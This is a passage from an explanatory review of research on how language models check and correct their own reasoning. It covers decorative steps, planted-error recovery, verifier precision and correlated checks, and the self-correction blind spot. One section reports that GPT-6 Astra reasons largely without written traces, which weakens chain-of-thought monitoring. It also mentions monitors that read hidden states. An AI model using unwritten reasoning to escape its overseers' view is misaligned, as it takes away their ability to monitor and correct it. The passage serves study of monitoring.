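TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong.

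For example, a trace in the divisor problem might reach 12 and then check it by writing "18 − 6 = 12". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 12 a probability of 0.99 after this check and 0.98 after a garbled version of it. When the earlier steps are garbled too, the probabilities are 0.60 after the original check and 0.10 after the garbled one. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.01 and 0.50, which is 0.255. If the model ignored the check, the last two probabilities might both be 0.10, and the score would be 0.005.

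Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in traces from Qwen3.6-35B, about a third for the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the same expression to more decimal places. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. In another trace, changing the numbers in a check of a trigonometric identity moved the model's confidence by less than one part in 100 billion.

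A real check can still get a low score. If the trace has already derived an answer soundly, the model should hardly need another confirmation, so the first difference should be small. A good reasoner also shouldn't abandon a sound derivation because the check after it contains a garbled number. The method forces an answer immediately after the step, so it can't measure whether the check would have made the model stop, continue, or go back. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe.

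Their most telling cases are those where the check could have corrected a mistake. They garbled the earlier steps, left a correct but low-scoring check in place, and selected the cases where the model still gave a wrong answer. The context contained the text needed to correct the mistake, but the model didn't use it. They then added to the model's hidden states a direction computed from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of those cases. So a model can write a valid check and fail to act on it, at least partly because of how later computation uses the text.

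### When the model changes its approach

A model can also abandon an approach before it has written any answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and sampled answers from copies saved at regular points in training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. They filtered the traces for cue words such as "wait", then used GPT-4o to judge whether each remaining trace contained a real change of strategy.

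About 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. For the smallest model, which produced most of the data, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, and traces without one were correct 16.4% of the time. That comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed its approach.

The mathematics results are a fairer test. There the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8, so more than half of it arose because shifts are more common on harder problems. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to change its approach when the current one is failing, and such a trace would often have reached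 a wrong answer anyway.

They also report figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but these are hard to rely on. Shifts occur in about 5% of its traces according to one table, but in at most 0.25% according to the text. The model's accuracy was just over 50%, far below what other researchers have measured on the same problems, so the prompt or the automatic marking may have been faulty.

After the model had finished an answer, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro called it again with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. This second pass, which is separate from any checking within the original reasoning trace, raised the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong. The gain on crosswords was under half a percentage point. The model could evidently fix many mathematical errors that it had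 not fixed through spontaneous checking, which is evidence against the idea that it reconsiders whenever that would be useful.

### Repairing a planted error

Experiments that insert an error on purpose give a more favourable picture. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. They then had another model, Llama 3.1 405B, introduce a mistake, such as moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model continued from the altered text as its own work, with no hint that anything was wrong.

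| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

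DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500, while the small model lost nearly its whole score on GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training in long reasoning, still recovered fairly often. In one trace it used an overtime rate of 1.5 that Llama 3.1 405B had inserted, then wrote that the problem "states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and recalculated. In other cases the model continued from the right number without mentioning the error.

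QwQ's self-checking depended on the style of the text before the error. When it continued from an opening written by another model, its GSM8K score dropped from 66.4% to 24.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0% under the same conditions. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied self-checking to a familiar writing style.

These errors may be easier to find than a model's own. If a planted error changes a number that appears in the question, the model can detect it by rereading the question. But a model that misunderstands a problem tends to write steps that agree with its misunderstanding. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be unnaturally easy to correct and suggest inserting wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability.

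### Rarely changing an answer and being useless

DeepSeek-R1 recovers from most planted errors, but its later version repairs few of its wrong first answers on contest problems. Much of the difference comes from where the counting starts. Silver and colleagues planted their errors within the first 100 tokens, usually well before a reasoning model states an answer, while Kang and colleagues count repairs only after the first answer. If the model writes "2 × 3 = 5", corrects it in the next line and then reaches the right answer, 12, their method records a right first answer and no repair. *ReasoningFlow* found far more local checks than global ones, so a count that starts at the first complete answer could miss most of the checking in a trace.

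By that point, earlier checks have also had a chance to remove slips, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from misread questions or problems that are too hard for the model. Repeating a flawed method tends to confirm its result. This would explain why the repair rate was much lower on AIME than on MATH-500, where a wrong first answer is more likely to be a slip on a problem the model can solve.

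Wrong answers can't be identified in advance, so a model has to check its right answers too, and those checks should change nothing. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen3-8B used about 3,300 tokens per trace after its first answer and gained 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, or roughly 94,000 tokens for each additional right answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used over 200,000 tokens for each additional right answer. A first attempt by Qwen3-8B takes just under 10,000 tokens per right answer. Late checking is therefore an inefficient way to gain accuracy on these problems, though it may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

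The evidence supports a narrower criticism. Models repeat answers without testing them, sometimes ignore a valid check that contradicts their earlier work, and leave errors that a simple request to reconsider would have fixed. Neither the number of times a trace contains "wait" nor the share of its checks that end in agreement measures these failures.

### Checking that leaves no text

All these methods depend on the model writing down its reasoning. In September 2026, reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility that models will write down less of it. The first was The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer.

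An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once for each token and has to write that token before it can run through them again. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes a token. Each extra pass allows more computation on the same problem without lengthening the trace. In principle, the model could compute 2 × 3 as 5 on one pass and correct it to 6 on the next, so that only the 6 appeared in the text.

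OpenAI objected to the reports. Kahn writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but unintentionally. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It might reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model needs, but so would making the model larger.

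In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) likewise says that better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Unwritten checking could therefore grow in models with no loops.

Astra can do a lot without written reasoning. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seems to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated how long a task Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.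 These results don't show whether Astra checks its work when it reasons silently.

If a model checked the answer 12 silently and then wrote it once, Kang and colleagues' method would find one candidate, no reflections and a successful first try. Zhao and colleagues could not alter the silent check, because their method changes only written steps. Any steps the model did write might score near zero, because it had reached the answer without them. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their detector misses changes of approach that the model doesn't put into words.

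The planted-error test would be more reliable because it scores only the final answer, so a silent repair still counts as a success. But researchers must be able to make the model continue from altered text, and Silver and colleagues note that many closed models don't allow this. Researchers could also use probes to look for silent checks in the hidden states, but only if they have access to the model's weights. Pachocki says OpenAI is working on monitors with that kind of access, to use alongside the written trace.

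## How much an imperfect check can add

An engineer can treat a model as a generator that is right with some probability p, whether it checks its work in writing, silently or not at all. A verifier placed after it accepts a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. If every problem is equally hard and every attempt is independent, p, a and f determine how much the check can add.

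### Drawing until the verifier accepts

In rejection sampling, software draws an answer from the generator, sends it to the verifier, and draws again if the verifier rejects it. Suppose p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Of 100 draws, 40 are correct and the verifier accepts 36 of them. The other 60 are wrong and it accepts 18 of those. So 36 of the 54 accepted answers are correct, or 67%. Each new draw has the same chances as the one it replaces, so the answer that finally gets through is also right 67% of the time. In general:

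precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as this precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy. Here it is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27. Substituting the formula for precision gives:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The gain is positive only if a is greater than f. It shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because there are hardly any right answers to find or hardly any wrong ones to remove.

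The denominator is the chance that the verifier accepts a given draw, so the expected number of draws per acceptance is 1 / (pa + (1 − p)f), or about 1.9 in the example. For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio of a to f, but the expected number of draws also depends on their size. A much stricter verifier with a = 0.09 and f = 0.03 would have the same 67% precision but need about 18.5 draws per acceptance.

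With a limited budget, the verifier may reject everything. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts that as a failure and derives the chance of returning a correct answer within n draws. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a draw, it is:

success within n draws = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With a single draw, this gives 0.36, which is worse than the generator's 0.40 alone, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-Bench Verified, where software agents fix real problems in existing code. When an agent had one attempt per problem, filtering its work through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

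### The answer may be there, but the verifier has to find it

Sampling coverage is the chance that at least one of n independent samples is correct:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coverage approaches 1 as the number of samples n grows, but a user needs one answer, so accuracy also depends on the verifier that selects it. A perfect verifier turns all of the coverage into accuracy. A verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers but never accepts wrong ones can reach the same accuracy with more samples. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, accuracy stays below coverage even with more samples.

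| Draws allowed (p = 0.4) | Coverage | Success with a = 0.9, f = 0 | Success with a = 0.9, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Real problems vary in difficulty, so coverage grows more slowly than this formula predicts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's success rates on individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With far more samples, coverage reaches 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stays near 43%.

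The precision formula also overestimates the gain from rejection sampling when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.75 on half the problems and 0.05 on the other half, which still averages 0.4. The verifier's precision across all draws is still 67%. But rejection sampling returns one answer per problem, and those answers are right 90% of the time on the easy half and 14% on the hard half, for an average of 52%. The gain is therefore 12 percentage points instead of the 27 given by the formula.

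Verifier gain calculated over a whole dataset may therefore be too optimistic. Lu and colleagues compared it with the actual gain from rejection sampling for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was stronger at ten attempts than at three. This makes verifier gain useful for ranking pairs, but predictions can correlate strongly with actual gains even if most of them are too high.

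### A generator that has already checked itself

Now suppose that checking inside the reasoning trace raises p from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures and the acceptance rates below are illustrative, not measured.

The engineer adds a second pass by the same model. The model already missed the errors in the remaining wrong answers while reasoning, so it may well accept them again. With a = 0.95 and f = 0.8, precision is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.24), or 0.73, a gain of about 3 points. A different checker with the same a but an f of 0.3 would raise precision to 0.88, a gain of about 18 points.

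The second pass also accepts more answers, about 90% compared with 76% for the different checker, mostly because it misses more errors.

Any checker can add less when the generator is better. The verifier from the first example, with a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, adds 27 points when p is 0.4 but 17.5 when p is 0.7. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain across 37 models and found it was smallest when models checked their own answers.

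### Five passes instead of one

An engineer might try to rescue a weak check by repeating it. The usual calculation assumes that the passes make independent errors, meaning that if one pass accepts a wrong answer, the next is no more likely to accept it. If all k passes must accept, each one then multiplies the odds of correctness by a/f:

odds after k passes = (p / (1 − p)) × (a / f)ᵏ

*Odds Law* (2026) uses this result to argue that reliability takes few checks, because the chance of returning a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of checks. A check with a = f leaves the odds unchanged, however often it runs.

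If errors are fully correlated, all five passes return the same verdict, so the last four add nothing. The table continues the example with p = 0.7 and a = 0.95.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Precision with f = 0.8 | Precision with f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| All five accept, independent errors | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| At least three of five accept, independent errors | 0.71 | 0.93 |
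| Five passes, fully correlated errors | 0.73 | 0.88 |

When all five checks must accept, a correct answer passes only 77% of the time, so the generator has to produce more answers, each needing up to five checks.

A majority vote can lower precision even when errors are independent. With f = 0.8, most passes accept a typical wrong answer, so voting raises its chance of acceptance from 0.80 to 0.94. The chance of accepting a correct answer rises less, from 0.95 to 0.999, because it was already close to 1. Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the eventual precision on a problem exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

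The errors of real checks are partly correlated. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, picking one at random for each call. On MATH-500, a majority vote of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call, and the final success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA's science questions, the vote reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

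*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* uses simulated verdicts to isolate the effect of correlated errors. The 2026 paper holds the error rate of a single check at 35% and changes only how errors depend on each other. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict of five checks raised balanced accuracy by 11 points when errors were independent and by 5 points when the checks shared a cause of error in the prompt. It lowered balanced accuracy by about 1 point when the errors were deliberately aligned.

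Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when every check must accept. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of fooling a check and, to begin with, assumes that checks never reject correct answers. Precision after k checks is then:

precision = p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

The first few checks remove the obvious errors, so the errors left for later checks are mostly hard to detect. Suppose p = 0.5, the average α is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Five checks then give a precision of 0.953, whereas the independence formula predicts 0.998, so the true failure rate is about 20 times the predicted one.

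If a share b of the wrong answers passes every check, no number of checks can raise precision above p / (p + (1 − p)b). With p = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the limit is 0.80. Han also considers verifiers that sometimes reject correct answers. If more wrong answers than correct ones are almost certain to pass each check, extra checks eventually remove correct answers faster than wrong ones, and precision falls. This can happen even when the first check raises precision.

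An engineer can estimate the correlation from two verdicts on each of many wrong answers, provided those answers come from the generator the engineer plans to use. Han's numerical tests use synthetic data, so they validate the method but don't establish how correlated real checkers are. The practical advice is to change the kind of checker or its source of evidence instead of adding more passes.

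### Accepting and retrying inside the trace

A model that tries a step, judges it and tries again on rejection is running a small version of rejection sampling. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyse this loop in a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In their simplified problem, an answer takes n steps, and accepting one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A rejected step leaves the state of the problem unchanged, and the model draws another. If p, a and f now describe single steps, then:

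accuracy without checking = pⁿ

accuracy with checking = (pa / (pa + (1 − p)f))ⁿ

Their theorem uses the false rejection rate e₋, which equals 1 − a, and the false acceptance rate e₊, which equals f. It assumes an infinite computation budget and that p, e₋ and e₊ are strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, reflection raises accuracy if e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, leaves it unchanged if the sum is 1, and lowers it if the sum is greater than 1. Lowering either error rate increases accuracy with reflection.

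The condition is the same as a ≥ f, so the checker only has to be better than chance. Small improvements at each step build up over a long problem. With p = 0.8, e₋ = 0.3 and e₊ = 0.2, a step that the checker accepts is right 93% of the time. Over ten steps, accuracy rises from 11% to 50%, and the model has to attempt about 17 steps.

The theorem assumes that each retry is a fresh draw with the same chances. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the rejected attempt stays in the context, where it can help the model avoid the mistake or lead it to repeat it. Yu and colleagues also note that a rejection is a sign that the step is hard for the model. They derive a stricter condition that guarantees a benefit even when retries get worse. If p = 0.8 and e₊ = 0.2, and the chance of producing and accepting a correct step falls by up to 10% with each retry, this condition guarantees a benefit only when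 e₋ is below about 14%, whereas the original theorem allows up to 80%. Reflection may still help when e₋ is above 14%.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. They trained the models from scratch to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. A rule-based program labelled the models' steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict those labels. Some learned one label per step, and others learned one for each calculation or cell. The researchers also tried a trace-back search, which returns to an earlier step after four rejections.

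These are results on the harder problems of the kind used in training, with one label per step for multiplication and detailed labels for Sudoku:

| Model and task | False rejection | False acceptance | Accuracy, no checking | With retries | With trace-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M, multiplication | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 35.5% |
| 4M, multiplication | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 53.0% |
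| 16M, multiplication | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| 4M, Sudoku | 0.2% | 17.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 16M, Sudoku | 0.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% |

The smallest multiplication model easily satisfies e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1, yet retries lowered its accuracy by 8 points. The experiment didn't meet the theorem's other assumptions. Models could reflect for 64 steps, then continued without checking. In multiplication, the researchers also sampled retries more randomly than first attempts, which probably made the retries less accurate. Rejecting a correct first attempt could therefore lower accuracy considerably.

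Trace-back worked well for Sudoku, where a wrong board often breaks a visible rule. In multiplication, a wrong running total looks like any other number, so the model has little basis for abandoning it. In the theory, trace-back beats simple retrying on sufficiently long problems only if the model rejects steps from a wrong state more often than steps from a right one, and is allowed enough attempts before going back.

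Reinforcement learning then made the checkers more lenient. For the 4-million-parameter multiplication model in the table, false rejections fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, while false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Accuracy with retries still increased from 62.2% to 77.0%, partly because first attempts at each step improved. False rejections are a problem during training because they use up a limited number of steps. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates and let the model choose when to check. It ended up checking 59.8% of its steps when the false rejection rate was 10%, and none when the rate was 40%.

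### The limits of resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak, cheap model could match a strong one if it made enough attempts, which was a popular hope that year. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger test sets determined whether the accepted programs were correct.

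Weaker models had lower precision, meaning a larger share of their accepted programs were wrong. Several had precision below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of resampling could close that gap, because resampling doesn't change precision.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. The best number of attempts was often under ten, even if computation was free. With a penalty of 4, none of the four models they examined benefited from more than five attempts, and if the penalty is high enough, it's best not to try at all. Easy tasks are solved early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

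These results come from old models, simple tasks and incomplete tests, but the ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Later work has clarified what determines the ceiling. Iyengar found that the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they had reported more false positives from weaker models. Iyengar measures false acceptances as a share of wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure them as a share of accepted programs. Because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, its accepted programs can be more reliable even if the tests catch a smaller share of its errors.

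An engineer should therefore measure f again after changing the generator. For verifiers that return a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number of scoring models that accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often fell to 9.

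Many systems skip the threshold and return the candidate with the highest score. When they draw many samples, their accuracy depends on whether the highest scores belong to correct or wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that if wrong answers have widely spread scores, drawing more candidates can make the selected answer worse. In Iyengar's data, one combined score selected the right answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it selected the right answer about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

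Since no fixed rule suits every case, Iyengar proposes measuring the generator and verifier on a small set of problems with known answers, then using the success formula to divide the budget between samples and checks. Across the tests, the best version of this method came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one test.

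## The same model or a different model as the checker

A verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers depend partly on which model wrote the answers. The easiest verifier to set up is the generator itself, called a second time. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much this second call helps and whether a different model would help more.

### Early results with a second pass

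By 2023, several papers had reported that language models gave better answers when prompted to look for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributed some of those gains to the use of known correct answers. In the earlier experiments, software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the revisions once they matched, so the model never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

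Huang and colleagues tested a loop in which the model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review. When the software running the loop had the correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, its accuracy fell with each review.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
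| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All of these figures except GPT-3.5's come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop on GSM8K is a difference of eight questions. But scores fell for every model on both tests.

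The researchers concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% if the prompt told it to "report any serious problems" but 58.0% if the prompt told it to verify the answer and explain. A prompt that hints at a mistake may lead the model to change its answer even when nothing is wrong.

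Some other reported gains also disappeared under fairer comparisons. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers over two rounds, using nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, an earlier paper's review prompt had contained instructions missing from its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the reviewed drafts scored 75.1.

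The paper's title was too broad even then. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) objected that other experiments had found more corrections than new mistakes. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found a clear net gain in mathematics when they ran a second pass on small models trained with reinforcement learning. The result that has held up is that simply asking a model to check an answer can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

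### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by showing a model the same error in two places. In one condition, Tsui inserts the error into the model's own response, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, and lets the model continue from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message and the model replies to it.

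The test has three sets of errors. One contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. Another contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error. The third contains 448 solutions to harder problems with genuine errors that language models had made. Tsui scores the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer, and defines the self-correction blind spot as:

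blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's response / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

On the GSM8K errors, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in 97.4% of cases when the error appeared in the user's message and 65.5% when it appeared in the model's own response, which gives a blind spot of 33%. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5% over all three sets. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97% on the GSM8K errors, so it almost never corrected errors in its own response that it could correct in a user's message.

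Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning trace switched off, Qwen3-14B had an average accuracy of 11.7% after an error in its own response. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as the 84.3% it reached with the trace switched on. The model evidently had the information needed to correct most of these errors.

Besides the apparent author, the two conditions differ in what the model has to do next. After an error in the user's message, the model has to write a new turn, whereas after an error in its own response it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from that of apparent authorship. The blind spot therefore applies most directly to a model continuing its own text. An engineer who runs a second pass can avoid it, at least in part, by opening a new conversation and presenting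 the answer as someone else's.

It is less clear how much this would help with real mistakes. Tsui collected wrong solutions written by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

These models had the knowledge to fix at least that share of their mistakes. The other nine-tenths are ambiguous, but many probably reflect missing knowledge, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem won't learn how when its mistake is attributed to someone else. In one of the two sources of errors, leaving out the hardest contest problems raised the rates from 6–10% to 10–13%, which fits this explanation. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them easy, so it is weak evidence of how many of its real errors a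 model could fix if it tried.

Tsui's score also counts only full corrections. A model that noticed an error but couldn't solve the problem would get no credit, whereas a verifier would succeed just by rejecting the answer. The 4.3% to 10.8% range therefore doesn't measure how often these models detect their own errors.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui blames the training data. People who write example answers for a model to imitate produce polished ones, and people who rate answers prefer those without visible mistakes, so few training examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in eight training sets. In all five ordinary sets, the median example contained none. Two large sets of traces from reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170.

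As with DeepSeek-AI's word counts, longer texts and common words exaggerate the difference. Tsui provides better evidence from an experiment in which training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces shrank its blind spot by 76%. Two of the three test sets were mathematical, though most of the traces were not. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response.

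Tsui also found a trace of the effect in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference between the two conditions at the last token of an error gives a direction that represents whose turn it is. Subtracting this direction while the model processed an error in its own response made it correct more errors. When the subtraction was strong, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a model's turn before making the correction, as if its own text were a user's message. The word "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it must work differently.

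Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the hidden state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If J_t is the matrix that turns a small change in the state at step t − 1 into a change at step t, the effect over T steps is a product:

F = J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

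The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which F stretches or shrinks particular directions. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes any disturbance die out. By the main theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The paper's measurements agree with this. ρ is 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, and their blind spots are above 60%. For two reasoning models, ρ is 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots are below 10%.

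Petrova and Vejsiu's argument has serious gaps. Their proof treats an error in the user's message as text and an error in the model's response as a disturbance to the hidden state. In Tsui's experiment, the model reads both errors as text, so the proof assumes the difference it should explain. Their treatment of "Wait" is also inconsistent. In the theory, a correction word works if its strength is above (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). This threshold is negative whenever ρ is above 1, so any word should remove a model's blind spot. But they check "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theorem implies there is no blind spot. Tsui's account has better support because it rests on an experiment that changed the training data.

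### Thirty-seven models check one another

Tsui measured whether models correct an error. Lu and colleagues measured whether they accept one, and whether it matters who made it. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models and 21 had post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. The nine tasks were:

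- three sets of generated puzzles and calculations: Sudoku, multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions
- two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AIME
- four sets of questions on common sense, graduate-level science, and science and social-science subjects from MMLU

Each verifier reasoned in writing before it gave a verdict. The researchers grouped the results by whether the answer came from the verifier itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family, and compared the verifier gain across the groups.

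Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from their own family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their family than weaker solvers did, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, and a little for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

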